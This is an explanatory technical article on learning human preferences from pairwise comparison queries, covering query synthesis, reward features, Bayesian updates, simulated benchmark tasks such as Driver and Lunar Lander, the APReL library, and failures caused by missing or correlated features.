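# Query synthesis for learning human preferences in simulated control and navigation tasks

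## What a preference query is and how the learning loop works

Query synthesis for preference learning is a way for a robot or software agent to learn what a person wants. A program computes two or more possible behaviours and shows them to the person, who chooses the one they prefer. The program then uses that choice to revise its estimate of the person's preferences. Most of the research uses simulated tasks such as driving, moving a robot arm or choosing a route, where a computer can generate any number of behaviours and a bad one harms nobody.

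In a preference query, a person compares examples of behavior and picks the one they prefer. In a simple driving query, the person watches two clips of an orange car coming up behind a slower white car. In one clip the orange car swings well out and takes its time; in the other it passes close and fast. The person picks the clip that looks more like the way they would want their own car to drive. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, used queries of this form. The white car moved the same way in both clips, so the person compared only the orange car's driving.

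### Why ask for comparisons

The obvious alternative to preference queries is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person wants from how they do the task. This works poorly when the person cannot do the task well. Few people can coordinate the seven joints of a robot arm at once, and a driver can only show how they drive, which may not be how they want to be driven. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) also cites awkward remote controls and cognitive limits, and concludes that near-optimal demonstrations are rare. Some situations, such as a choice between two bad outcomes, hardly ever appear in recorded driving, but a simulator can stage them.

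Giving numerical scores doesn't require skill, but it requires more precision than people have. It is easier to say which of two lane changes felt safer than to decide whether one of them is a 6 or a 7 for safety.

Comparisons are easy to answer, but each answer gives little information. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which describes a software library for these methods, gives the example of a car that speeds up at an intersection in one clip and slows down in the other. The person's choice carries at most one bit. Ten such answers can separate at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, while the thing to learn is a set of continuous quantities. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) calls preference-based learning "very inefficient" on these grounds. People will also answer only a limited number of questions.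 Sadigh's user study asked each participant ten, and *CRED* (2026), which presents a newer method of designing questions for robots, reports a study with six per task. With so few questions, wasting even one loses a large share of the information a person can give, which is why these methods compute their questions carefully.

### Trajectories, features and reward

A trajectory is a finite sequence of states and actions, such as one drive or one route. In the driving simulator, a state holds the positions, headings and speeds of the cars, and an action is a command to steer or accelerate. A feature is a number computed from a trajectory. Sadigh used five for driving: closeness to the edge of the road, position within the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and closeness to the other car. Summing each feature over the time steps of a trajectory ξ gives a short list of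 numbers, Φ(ξ).

The reward is the score that the person is assumed to give the trajectory, usually without being able to state it. In most of this work it is a weighted sum of the features:

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

The reward weights w determine how much each feature counts and whether it raises or lowers the reward, so learning what the person wants reduces to learning w. In one of the navigation tasks in *CRED*, the weights trade off distance against terrain. Each unit of distance lowers the reward by 1, plus a further 2 on grass or 0.1 on concrete. Ten units over grass therefore score −30, while a detour of 25 units over concrete scores −27.5, so the detour has the higher reward. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number wouldn't change that ranking. Researchers therefore fix the overall size of w, for example by giving it length 1, and learn only its direction.

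This is a strong simplification because it assumes that somebody has already written down the right features. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), an earlier version of the *CRED* work, explicitly assumes that the robot knows the features. The task is then to find weights that still hold in new surroundings.

### One turn of the loop

The learner, the program that estimates the reward weights w, keeps a probability distribution over their possible values, called its belief. Before any question, it treats all directions of w as equally likely. A toy example with two features and two possible people shows what happens next. The features are time lost and closeness to the other car, both of which lower the reward. A cautious person minds closeness more, and a hurried person minds lost time more. The table gives the reward each person would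 assign to the two ways of passing.

| | Wide pass, Φ = (3, 1) | Tight pass, Φ = (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, w = (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Hurried, w = (−0.8, −0.6) | −3.0 | −2.6 |

The belief starts at 50% for "cautious" and 50% for "hurried". The person picks the wide pass. This doesn't prove that the person is cautious, because people make mistakes, and options with similar rewards are easy to confuse. A choice model turns the rewards into the probability of each answer. Under the usual model, a reward gap of 0.4 means that a cautious person picks the wide pass about 60% of the time and a hurried person about 40%. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the observed answer for that type of person, then rescales the results to add up to one. The belief in "cautious" rises to 60%. A second answer of the same strength would raise it to 69%.

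Suppose the learner had instead asked about a pass with features (1, 1) against one with features (3, 3). Both people prefer the first by the same margin, so the learner's belief stays at 50% whatever the answer. An acquisition function scores how useful a question would be to the learner, and any sensible one would score this question lower than the original.

Sadigh's algorithm runs the same steps with continuous weights. It samples possible weights from the current belief, computes the pair of trajectories for which the person's answer should rule out the most weights, shows them the pair, updates the belief and starts again. It looks only one question ahead. Bıyık and colleagues explain that this is the norm because planning the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, so an exact solution is practical only for small problems.

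After the last question, the learner takes an estimate of w from the belief, commonly the average, and a planner looks for the behaviour with the highest estimated reward. The result may be a single trajectory or a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in any state the agent meets. The *CRED* study tested the learned rewards on physical robots.

### Checking what the learner has learned

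Researchers can't look up a real person's weights, so they do much of their testing with a simulated user, a program that answers queries from a known reward. Sadigh used an ideal simulated user, which computed the true reward of both trajectories and compared them. Because the researcher knows the true weights, they can measure the estimate's error after every answer.

Two measures of this recur in the literature. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the true and the estimated weights, (w · w_true) / (|w| |w_true|), where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. Reward correlation is the correlation between the true and the estimated reward across a set of trajectories, so it compares the weights only through the scores they produce. Sadigh averaged alignment over the whole belief, which gives 0 before the first question, while *CRED* reports reward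 correlation. High values need careful interpretation, because the cautious and the hurried person above have an alignment of 0.96 but give opposite answers about how to pass.

### Computed questions and questions from a pool

The learner can get the trajectories for a question in two ways. In pool-based selection, which the *APReL* library uses, it chooses the best question it can make from a fixed set of existing trajectories. Scoring the questions is simple but laborious, because a pool of 1,000 trajectories contains 499,500 pairs. In query synthesis, the learner computes the trajectories itself by solving for the car's actions, so it can find questions that a fixed pool may not contain.

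*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) compares query synthesis with a pool-based method on a unicycle robot, a simple model of a wheeled robot that drives forward and turns. The task was to tune the controller that keeps the robot on a given path. Synthesis guided by an acquisition function performed best in every experiment, although the pool-based method matched it in some. A third method, which drew settings at random from the whole continuous range, did consistently worse than the pool-based method. Being able to ask about any settings therefore seems to help little without a good way of choosing which ones to ask about.

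The idea of a learner that makes up its own questions is much older than its use in robotics. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gave it a formal framework. In what Angluin called a membership query, the learner presents an example and asks whether it belongs to an unknown category. One illustration uses the category of all pairs of poker hands in which the first beats the second, so each membership query is a comparison, though one with a correct answer.

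Angluin also proved limits. If the unknown is a single string of n binary digits and the learner can only ask "is it this one?", each "no" rules out one candidate, so the worst case takes 2ⁿ − 1 questions, which is over a million for 20 digits. Twenty questions would be enough if each one halved the remaining candidates, but the learner cannot ask such questions in this setting. Composing its own questions therefore helps a learner only when good questions are available. Angluin warns in the same paper that if the examples are X-rays of possible tumours, it may be hard for a program to generate a complete image with just the features it needs to ask about.

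Early results were good as long as a program answered the queries. In *Constructing Hidden Units Using Examples and Queries* (1990), Baum and Lang used queries to train neural networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks with as many as 200 hidden units. Ordinary training without queries had struggled with just 50 hidden units, taking 150 hours of computing time to produce networks that fit only 90% of their training data.

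In 1992 the same two researchers reported that the method failed when people answered its queries in a handwritten digit recognition task. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) recount in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that the program typically showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were very inconsistent. Many of the images contained no recognisable symbol. The algorithm was working correctly. The most efficient way to find the border between 5 and 7 is to ask about points near it, but people have no settled opinion about those points. Angluin and colleagues note that psychologists find the same thing for concepts in general.

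*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) presents pools as a remedy for this problem, because examples drawn from real data show something real. Synthesis remained appealing where no person had to read the query. The survey describes a "robot scientist" from 2004 that designed its own yeast experiments and ran them in a laboratory, at a hundredth of the cost of randomly generated ones.

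By 2012, Riad Akrour and colleagues, and separately Aaron Wilson and colleagues, had agents learning how to act from comparisons between their behaviours. Active methods before 2017 typically chose their queries by searching a discrete or sampled set. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), the conference paper behind the driving example, returned to synthesising queries. It uses numerical optimisation to generate continuous trajectories from scratch, in scenes with other moving agents. Every trajectory must obey the system's dynamics, so a car in a query cannot jump sideways or stop instantly.

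That constraint ensures that a computed drive always looks like a drive, which avoids the problem of computed digits that could look like smudges. But a question can still be hard to answer when both clips make sense. If the learner puts the odds of an answer at 50:50, either it is still uncertain about what the person wants or the person does not care either way. In the second case, the answer is random and the question is wasted. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) warns that queries chosen only to reduce the learner's uncertainty "may be very difficult for the human to answer", and proposes weighing the information in an answer against the person's ability to give it with confidence. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot directs the person's attention to particular features in each query, and the choice model gives those features more influence on the answer.

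## Simulated tasks and the features written for them

The toy example of the two ways to pass started with feature values already given. In practice, a simulator produces each trajectory and a hand-written function computes its features. If a person cares about something that none of the features measures, asking more questions will not reveal it.

### Seven recurring tasks

Many methods that followed Sadigh's share a small set of simulated tasks. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) used six of them, and papers from 2019 added a reaching task for the Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm.

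| Task | Dynamics and controls | Features | What it is good for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | None: the output equals the control input | The control inputs themselves | The choice of questions, without any physics |
| Driver | A car on a 2D road with another car; steering and acceleration | Distance to lane centre, speed, heading, closeness to the other car | Trade-offs around another moving agent |
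| Lunar Lander | A spacecraft descending to a landing pad | Final heading angle, final distance to the pad, total rotation, path length, final vertical speed, flight duration | A larger number of weights |
| Mountain Car | A car in a valley that can only accelerate left or right | Furthest point right, furthest point left, time to reach the flag | Features that the physics ties together |
| Swimmer | A simulated swimming body | Horizontal displacement, vertical displacement, total distance | Movement that depends indirectly on the controls |
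| Tosser | A two-jointed device that throws a capsule towards two baskets | Furthest distance, greatest height, number of flips, final distance to the closest basket | Tastes that differ from person to person |
| Fetch reaching | A robot arm that reaches for an object past an obstacle | Closeness to the object, the table and the obstacle; average speed | Many controls, on a robot that also exists in hardware |

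Bıyık and Sadigh give a reason only for the linear system, and what the other tasks are good for has to be worked out from their design. A linear system has a state x, a control input u and an output y, which follow

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ,  yₜ = C xₜ + D uₜ.

The linear system task sets the matrices A, B and C to zero and D to the identity, so the output y equals the control input u. The first output is the feature vector, so choosing the controls is the same as choosing the features. Random controls also spread evenly over all possible feature vectors, which they don't do in a task with real physics. This was the only one of the six tasks in which the simulated user made mistakes.

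This makes the linear system useful for diagnosing why a method fails. Among the methods that Bıyık and Sadigh compared, the one that computed each question separately by continuous optimisation did best on the linear system but poorly on Lunar Lander and Tosser. It used the same rule for scoring questions on all three, so the search for trajectories probably caused the difference. Bıyık and Sadigh also suspect the search, because the optimisation is non-convex and can get stuck at a mediocre solution. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Anari and colleagues, 2019) describes a later linear system that has six states and three controls and uses the average of each state as a feature. That version puts some dynamics back, so it separates the effects of the scoring rule and the search less cleanly.

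People agreed more about Driver than about Tosser when Bıyık and Sadigh had ten people answer 150 questions on each. On Driver, most people's weights were close together. The exceptions were one person who preferred a collision to leaving the road and another who regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. On Tosser, some people aimed for the green basket but thought the red one was better than a miss, while three preferred the red one. Others preferred a long throw that missed to a hit on red, because the long throw at least looked like an attempt at green.

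### From a drive to four numbers

The appendix of *Asking Easy Questions* gives formulas for Driver, Tosser and Fetch. The four Driver features are averages over the time steps of a drive:

- Φ₁, lane keeping: exp(−30 d₁²), where d₁ is the distance to the nearest lane centre.
- Φ₂, speed error: (v − 1)², where v is the car's speed.
- Φ₃, heading: cos θ, where θ is the angle between the car and the road.
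- Φ₄, closeness: exp(−7 d₂² − 3 d₃²), where d₂ and d₃ are the sideways and lengthways distances to the other car.

The exponentials turn a distance into a score between 0 and 1 that matters only at short range. In Φ₄ the larger constant applies sideways, so the zone around the other car is about one and a half times as long as it is wide.

Here is the calculation for a wide and a tight pass, simplified to three moments: half a unit behind the other car, alongside it, and half a unit ahead. Suppose lane centres are 0.2 units apart and the car keeps a speed of 0.9 in both passes. In the wide pass, the car moves fully into the next lane, turning by 12° on the way out and back. In the tight pass, it moves only 0.1 units, onto the lane line, and turns by 6°. The averages use unrounded values.

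| Feature | Drive | Behind | Alongside | Ahead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Wide | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| | Tight | 1 | e^(−0.3) = 0.741 | 1 | 0.914 |
| Speed error | Both | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Heading | Wide | cos 12° = 0.978 | 1 | 0.978 | 0.985 |
| | Tight | cos 6° = 0.995 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Closeness | Wide | e^(−0.75) = 0.472 | e^(−0.28) = 0.756 | 0.472 | 0.567 |
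| | Tight | 0.472 | e^(−0.07) = 0.932 | 0.472 | 0.626 |

The feature vectors are (1.000, 0.010, 0.985, 0.567) for the wide pass and (0.914, 0.010, 0.996, 0.626) for the tight one. A comparison depends only on their difference, ΔΦ = (0.086, 0, −0.011, −0.059). The person prefers the wide pass if w · ΔΦ is positive, that is, if

0.086 w₁ − 0.011 w₃ − 0.059 w₄ > 0.

The speed weight w₂ has dropped out, so the answer to this question gives the learner no information about speed. It also doesn't show whether someone who picks the wide pass dislikes being close to the other car or just dislikes straddling the lane line.

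The feature formulas restrict which preferences the learner can represent. The speed error is smallest at v = 1, so no weights describe a person whose favourite speed is 0.8. In Tosser, the basket feature is exp(−3 d₄), where d₄ is the final distance to the closest basket, so a perfect throw into either basket scores 1. To represent a preference for the nearer red basket, the learner has to put a negative weight on distance thrown (or use height or flips), which makes someone who wants the red basket look like someone who dislikes long throws.

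More features can fix this while keeping the weighted sum. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, had a Fetch robot put a banana on one of three shelves and described each trajectory with 13 features. For speed y, scaled from 0 to 1, they included both y and y(1 − y). With weights a and b on these, the reward a·y + b·y(1 − y) peaks at y = ½ + a/(2b) when b is positive. With a = 0.4 and b = 1, the favourite speed is 0.7. The learner can therefore find the favourite speed by learning one more weight.

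### Averages, extremes and final values

Driver averages its features over time, while Tosser records the greatest height and the final distance to a basket. Lunar Lander's features include both final values and totals. *APReL*, by Bıyık and colleagues, starts with features of single time steps and sums them over the trajectory. It also notes that because people compare whole trajectories, a researcher may define features on the whole trajectory directly.

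Averaging closeness over a trajectory affects what the learner can distinguish. A Driver trajectory lasts 50 time steps, so a single step in which the two cars coincide adds 1/50 = 0.02 to the average. Following the other car at a distance of 1.14 units for the entire drive also gives 0.02, because exp(−3 × 1.14²) ≈ 0.02. A momentary collision and a long, calm drive behind another car can therefore have the same feature value. Recording the greatest closeness instead would separate them, but it would not distinguish one near miss from five.

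Sums also have a problem when trajectories vary in length, because a longer flight adds more to every feature's total. But they suit reinforcement learning, which normally uses a reward at every step, whereas a maximum is known only once the trajectory ends. *CRED* uses a discounted sum, which gives each later step slightly less weight.

### What the two clips have in common

In Bıyık and Sadigh's formulation, both trajectories in a question begin in the same state, so the person compares only what the car does. In principle, the optimiser can choose that state and every other agent's actions, but in their experiments they fixed the other agents' actions "to acquire more realistic trajectories". An optimiser that controlled the other car could easily make it do something no driver would do, and the person would then be judging a strange situation.

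If the other car always behaves the same way, people's answers provide little information about how they would want to drive in other traffic. *CRED* instead varies the surroundings from question to question, for instance the wind in Lunar Lander or the surface of streets.

The length and detail of the controls mainly affect computing time. The Driver car receives a steering and an acceleration value five times and holds each for ten steps, so a drive has ten free numbers and a pair of drives has 20. A Tosser trajectory has only four, two for each of two joints, although the simulation runs for 1,000 steps while the capsule falls, flies and lands. Fetch takes 19 position commands per trajectory. *Asking Easy Questions* left Fetch out of its tests of continuous optimisation because that was too many. For its study with real people, the paper also dropped Fetch's average-speed feature and had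 the robot move straight to its final position.

Holding each command for several steps keeps the search small but rules out quick corrections. A person who cares about how fast a car reacts may never see two clips that differ in that respect.

### The same steps in software

APReL packages these steps as a Python library. It builds on OpenAI Gym, a standard interface through which a program resets a simulation, sends it an action and receives the next state. The call `aprel.Environment(gym_env, feature_func)` joins a Gym task to a feature function that the researcher writes. This function takes a trajectory as a list of state–action pairs and returns its features. The library only needs to run the simulation, so the user doesn't need to know the task's equations.

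A trajectory object stores the state–action pairs, the features and the location of a video clip to show the person. Users can't overwrite individual pairs, because the edited sequence might no longer obey the task's dynamics. They can replace any of the modules that handle the type of question, the choice model, the belief and the selection of the next question. The question can be a plain comparison, a comparison with an "about equal" option or a full ranking.

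APReL's *Example*, a tutorial on the library's website, applies this to Mountain Car. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* page describes the task: the car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill, with positions from −1.2 to 0.6 and speeds up to 0.07. The tutorial's features are the lowest position, the highest position and the average speed. It generates ten random trajectories of up to 300 steps, which make 45 possible pairs, and asks a person ten questions chosen from them. (As printed, the code seeds `env` before creating it; the line should refer to `gym_env`.)

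### Putting features on one scale

On random Mountain Car trajectories, the tutorial finds a standard deviation of 0.003 for average speed and 0.074 for the highest position, about 25 times as much. Without rescaling, speed would need a weight about 25 times as large to have the same influence. A prior that treats all directions of w as equally likely gives such uneven weights a low probability, so the learner would start with a strong bias toward speed having little influence.

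The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation. *Asking Easy Questions* scales its features to unit variance under uniformly random actions. The APReL tutorial also subtracts the mean, which doesn't affect comparisons because it subtracts the same mean from both trajectories.

Scaling the features also changes how reliable people's answers are assumed to be. In the driving example, ΔΦ has a length of only 0.105. With weights of length 1, that is the largest reward gap anyone could have between the two passes, and the usual choice model then gives the preferred pass just a 53% chance of being chosen. If every feature had a standard deviation of 0.05 in random drives, scaling would make the gap 20 times larger and raise that chance to 89%, even with the same person and the same clips. The choice model uses a fixed scale for reward gaps, so the researcher's choice of units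 affects how much weight the learner gives each answer.

Alignment also depends on the units of the features. Multiplying a feature by ten means dividing its weight by ten to keep the same reward, which changes the weight vector's direction. Two studies of the same task that scale the features differently can therefore report different alignments for equally good estimates.

Random actions are convenient for measuring spread but produce mostly incompetent behaviour. In the tutorial's random trajectories, the car's highest position averages −0.344, and a climb to 0.4 is ten standard deviations above that. The scale therefore comes from trajectories quite unlike the ones people want. Myers and colleagues got better trajectories for Lunar Lander by inventing ten reward functions, training a policy for each and recording 100 flights per policy. Even so, in the flight they print as an example,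 the distance to the pad is 5.4 after scaling and centring, while the final vertical speed is −0.6. Scaling evens out features across the whole set, but one feature can still dominate a particular comparison.

Rare events cause a related problem. If a robot drops something in one trajectory out of a thousand, the yes-or-no feature for dropping has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Dividing the feature by its standard deviation makes a single drop count as a difference of more than 30 units, so under the learner's prior, people probably have a very strong preference about drops, for or against.

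### Features that no question can separate

Suppose two features always move together, so that in every possible pair the difference in the second is c times the difference in the first. Their contribution to the reward gap is then

w₁ ΔΦ₁ + w₂ ΔΦ₂ = (w₁ + c w₂) ΔΦ₁.

Only the combination w₁ + c w₂ affects the person's answer. Any two sets of weights with the same value of w₁ + c w₂ predict the same answer to every question, so the learner can't distinguish them, whichever acquisition function it uses.

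In the Mountain Car tutorial, the person answering the queries tried to make the car go as far to the right as possible. After ten answers, the estimated weights were −0.28 for the lowest position, 0.73 for the highest position and 0.62 for average speed. The tutorial explains that all three features are correlated because the car has to back up the left slope of the valley and gather speed before it can climb the right one. A person who cared only about the highest position would have true weights of (0, 1, 0), and the estimate's alignment with those weights would be just 0.73.

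The policy trained on these weights still reached the flag, but it also backed up as far as it could, which nobody had asked for. This did no harm here, but if there were a cliff on the left, the same weights would send the car towards it. Correlated features often go unnoticed because the estimate works in the environment used for the queries, even though it fails where the features are no longer correlated.

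Three of the banana task's 13 features are yes-or-no indicators for the top, middle and bottom shelf, and exactly one of them is 1 in each trajectory. Adding the same amount to all three weights therefore raises the reward of every trajectory equally and changes no preference. The robot can still learn which shelf a person likes. But Myers and colleagues measured, among other things, the squared error between true and estimated weights, which includes differences that have no effect on preferences. On this task they found no significant difference in squared error between well-chosen and random questions. They suggest that the set of trajectories was small or that its extreme feature values made learning easy. The redundant indicators may also have contributed by adding error that no question could remove.

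If a feature has the same value in both trajectories of every pair, ΔΦᵢ is always zero and wᵢ never affects a prediction. The learner's belief about wᵢ then changes only through what it learns about the other weights, because the overall size of w is fixed. This happened to speed in the two passes. It could also happen to the time taken to reach the flag, one of Bıyık and Sadigh's features for Mountain Car, since all the available trajectories get the same value if none of them reaches the flag.

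A researcher can look for both faults before asking anyone anything. The check takes a few thousand random pairs of trajectories and measures how their feature differences spread out. APReL keeps the features of a set of trajectories in a matrix, one row per trajectory, so a few lines are enough:

```python
F = trajectory_set.features_matrix
i, j = np.random.randint(len(F), size=(2, 5000))
D = F[i] - F[j]
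print(D.std(axis=0))                      # spread of each feature
values, vectors = np.linalg.eigh(D.T @ D / len(D))
print(values)                             # spread of each combination
```

A spread near zero in the first output indicates a feature that barely varies. This output requires unscaled features, because dividing by the standard deviation gives even a nearly constant feature the same spread as the others. The second output works best on scaled features. Each eigenvalue is the mean squared reward gap that a person would see if their weights pointed along the matching eigenvector. If it is near zero, nobody could express a preference along that direction, and the eigenvector shows which features are responsible.

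If two scaled features have a correlation of 0.95, the eigenvalues are 2(1 + 0.95) = 3.9 and 2(1 − 0.95) = 0.1. Someone who likes both features sees a typical gap of √3.9 ≈ 2.0 and gives the answer that fits their preferences about 88% of the time. For someone who likes the first feature and dislikes the second, the typical gap is √0.1 ≈ 0.3 and the rate falls to about 58%, so identifying their preferences takes far more answers.

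The check only covers the trajectories in the sample. Query synthesis can compute behaviour that random actions almost never produce, such as a car that gets far to the right without backing up much first. A few pairs of such trajectories may separate features that looked inseparable. But an eigenvalue that is exactly zero because of how the features are defined, as with the shelves, will stay at zero whatever the optimiser finds. The check also can't detect a feature that the researcher forgot to include. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) cites the difficulty of designing a representative set of features as a reason to learn features from comparisons as well.

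### The tasks in 2025 and 2026

*CRED*, from March 2026, still uses Lunar Lander, with vertical speed and horizontal position as features, and lets the learner set the wind power between 1 and 20. Its other two tasks are newer and involve a robot arm that carries coffee across a cluttered table and a delivery robot on a street network. The table task runs on MuJoCo, the physics engine also used for Tosser. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, also from 2026, uses the unicycle robot instead of any of the seven tasks. Methods that learn a neural reward model have introduced other tasks, including a map with a goal and a trap, a car-racing game, mazes and simulated walking robots.

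*Gymnasium* (2024) describes the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym, and *CRED* uses Gymnasium's version of Lunar Lander. APReL's documentation still specifies a task from the original Gym, so a Gymnasium task may need a small adapter.

Tasks with the same name can have different features in different papers. Bıyık and Sadigh's Lunar Lander has six features, Myers and colleagues used eight, including the game's own score, and *CRED* uses two. Sadigh's version of Driver has five features, and a later version has four because it drops the feature for the edge of the road. A learner usually needs fewer questions when it has fewer weights to find, so the numbers of questions that different papers report for Lunar Lander can't be compared directly.

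## When hand-written features are not enough

If a person's preferences depend on something outside the feature list, the learner fits their answers using only the listed features. In the earlier example with two ways of passing, the only features are time lost and closeness. This person is hurried, with weights of −0.8 on time lost and −0.6 on closeness, but they also hate hard braking. Each hard brake lowers their reward by 3, and no feature measures it. Suppose every tight pass in the questions happens to include a hard brake.

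The wide pass is then worth −3.0 to this person and the tight pass −2.6 − 3 = −5.6, so they pick the wide pass about 93% of the time. The learner can only attribute this to a dislike of closeness. Each such answer multiplies the odds of "cautious" by about 1.5, and ten in a row raise its probability from 50% to 98%. The car will then pass wide even where a tight pass needs no braking, although this person would prefer the tight pass there. More questions of the same kind will make the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

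If hard braking were equally common in wide and tight passes, the person's answers would depend on the braking and split about evenly between wide and tight passes. The learner's belief would stay around 50%, and the person would appear to be answering carelessly. This failure is less harmful because the learner stays uncertain and a program has some chance of detecting the problem.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) include unobserved features like this in their diagram of how preference learning fails. Their experiments also show that the learned reward can depend on the wrong feature even when the right ones are available. They trained neural reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks, then trained a policy on each learned reward.

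| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore favoured a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have favoured a smaller absolute distance. Under that reward, moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head scored better than feeding the person. Accuracy on unseen comparisons didn't reveal the problem, because those comparisons came from the same kind of trajectories.

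Listing every conceivable feature is a risky remedy because irrelevant features can reduce performance. In the reaching task, the true reward did not depend on joint angles or joint speeds, and performance fell almost linearly as Tien and colleagues included more of these inputs.

### Learning one more feature from the answers

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* keeps four hand-written driving features and adds a fifth, which a small neural network computes from the car's lane position, heading, speed and distance to the other car:

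r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄ + w₅φ_net

Training adjusts the network and the weights together so that the trajectory the person chose in each question gets the higher reward. The network's output stays between −1 and 1, which keeps it on a similar scale to the other features.

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions, ten times as many as in Sadigh's study. Seventy answers trained the network, and the other 30 were used to pick the best five of 40 training runs. On a further 75 test questions, adding the fifth feature improved prediction accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best. With hand-written features alone, the drives that the learned rewards scored highest were almost identical for all but one driver. With the fifth feature, they differed visibly from driver to driver. For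 the driver whose training failed, however, the highest-scoring drive was no longer safe.

A network can only combine the inputs it receives. For one driver, the learned feature treated being in front of the other car the same as being behind it, because the network received only the distance between the cars. Adding an input that depended on which car was ahead removed this symmetry and showed that the driver preferred to be in front. The original network would also fail on the hard-braking example, because its inputs include the speed at one moment but not the change in speed. Someone would still have to think of adding acceleration as an input.

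The method also chose its 100 questions using only the hand-written features and trained the network afterwards, so it did not choose any of them based on what the network still had to learn.

### Replacing the weighted sum

Sometimes the right feature is on the list but the weighted sum cannot use it properly, as with a driver whose favourite speed lies in the middle of the range. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, drop the weights and model the reward with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. Its main assumption is that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. A kernel turns the distance between two feature vectors Ψ and Ψ′ into a correlation between their rewards:

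k(Ψ, Ψ′) = exp(−θ ‖Ψ − Ψ′‖²)

With θ = 1, the correlation between two trajectories is 0.78 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. Bıyık and colleagues adjust this kernel slightly so that one reference point has a reward of zero, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

Suppose a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, and the two have very different features. The choice model gives this answer the probability F((f_A − f_B)/(√2 σ)), where f_A and f_B are the two rewards, F is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how noisy people's answers are. If √2 σ = 1, fitting means finding the rewards that maximise

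log F(f_A − f_B) − ½(f_A² + f_B²).

The first term favours rewards that agree with the answer, and the second keeps them near their starting value of zero. The maximum lies at f_A = 0.38 and f_B = −0.38. A third trajectory at a distance of 0.5 from A and far from B then gets an estimated reward of 0.78 × 0.38 = 0.30, even though no question included it. With more answers, the second term becomes −½ fᵀK⁻¹f, where f lists all the rewards and K holds the kernel values for every pair of trajectories in the questions. The exact belief is no longer Gaussian, so the method uses the Laplace approximation, which substitutes a Gaussian centred on the maximum, with a spread that depends on how sharply the expression curves there.

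A study with a Fetch robot tested the method on a version of mini-golf. Ten people each gave eight targets secret scores from 2 to 9. The robot didn't know where the targets were and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which served as the two features. A weighted sum of speed and angle is highest at an extreme, so it can't favour a target in the middle. After 15 questions per method, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of test answers and the linear model 62%. On a nine-point scale, people rated the robot's final shots 6.9 with the Gaussian process and 3.4 with the linear model. With random questions, the Gaussian process predicted 62% of test answers and people rated its shots 5.1, so the choice of questions mattered too. The task suited the method, though, because it had only two features and a reward that no weighted sum could represent.

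The Gaussian process's flexibility can make it slower to learn. In simulations with up to 200 questions where the true reward was a weighted sum of the features, it matched the linear model on Driver (four features) and Tosser (two), but on Swimmer (ten) it was still behind after 200 questions. The Gaussian process also can't recover a missing feature, since it always gives two drives with identical listed features the same reward.

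### Asking for the reason

The comparison between the wide and the tight pass left two explanations open: a dislike of closeness and a dislike of straddling the lane line. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, simply ask which feature was most responsible for the choice. They assume that a person is more likely to name a feature if it differs a lot between the two trajectories and matters a lot to them. The probability of naming feature f is proportional to

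exp(β |w_f| |ΔΦ_f|),

where β measures how reliably people identify the right feature.

In the toy example, time lost and closeness both differ by 2. With β = 2.5, the value used in the paper's simulations with imperfect users, a cautious person names closeness 73% of the time and a hurried person does so 27% of the time. If the person picks the wide pass and names closeness as the reason, the estimated probability that they are cautious rises to 80%, compared with 60% from the choice alone.

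Ten people answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with a feature question. In new driving scenes, they preferred the drive based on the comparisons with feature questions 74% of the time. The two sets had the same number of questions but did not take equal effort, because each comparison with a feature question asks for two answers. People seemed to compare more carefully when they also had to give a reason. In a pilot study, the estimated reliability of their comparisons rose from 1.6 to 5.65. The choice of questions may explain part of this increase, because the algorithm picked pairs that differed in very few features.

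Basu and colleagues also let people skip the feature question. For one simulated user, this raised the probability that the learner assigned to nearly correct weights from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the learner accounted for likely skips when choosing its questions, that probability fell to 0.23. The researchers had expected an improvement and suspect that their acquisition function, volume removal, interacts badly with this model of the user.

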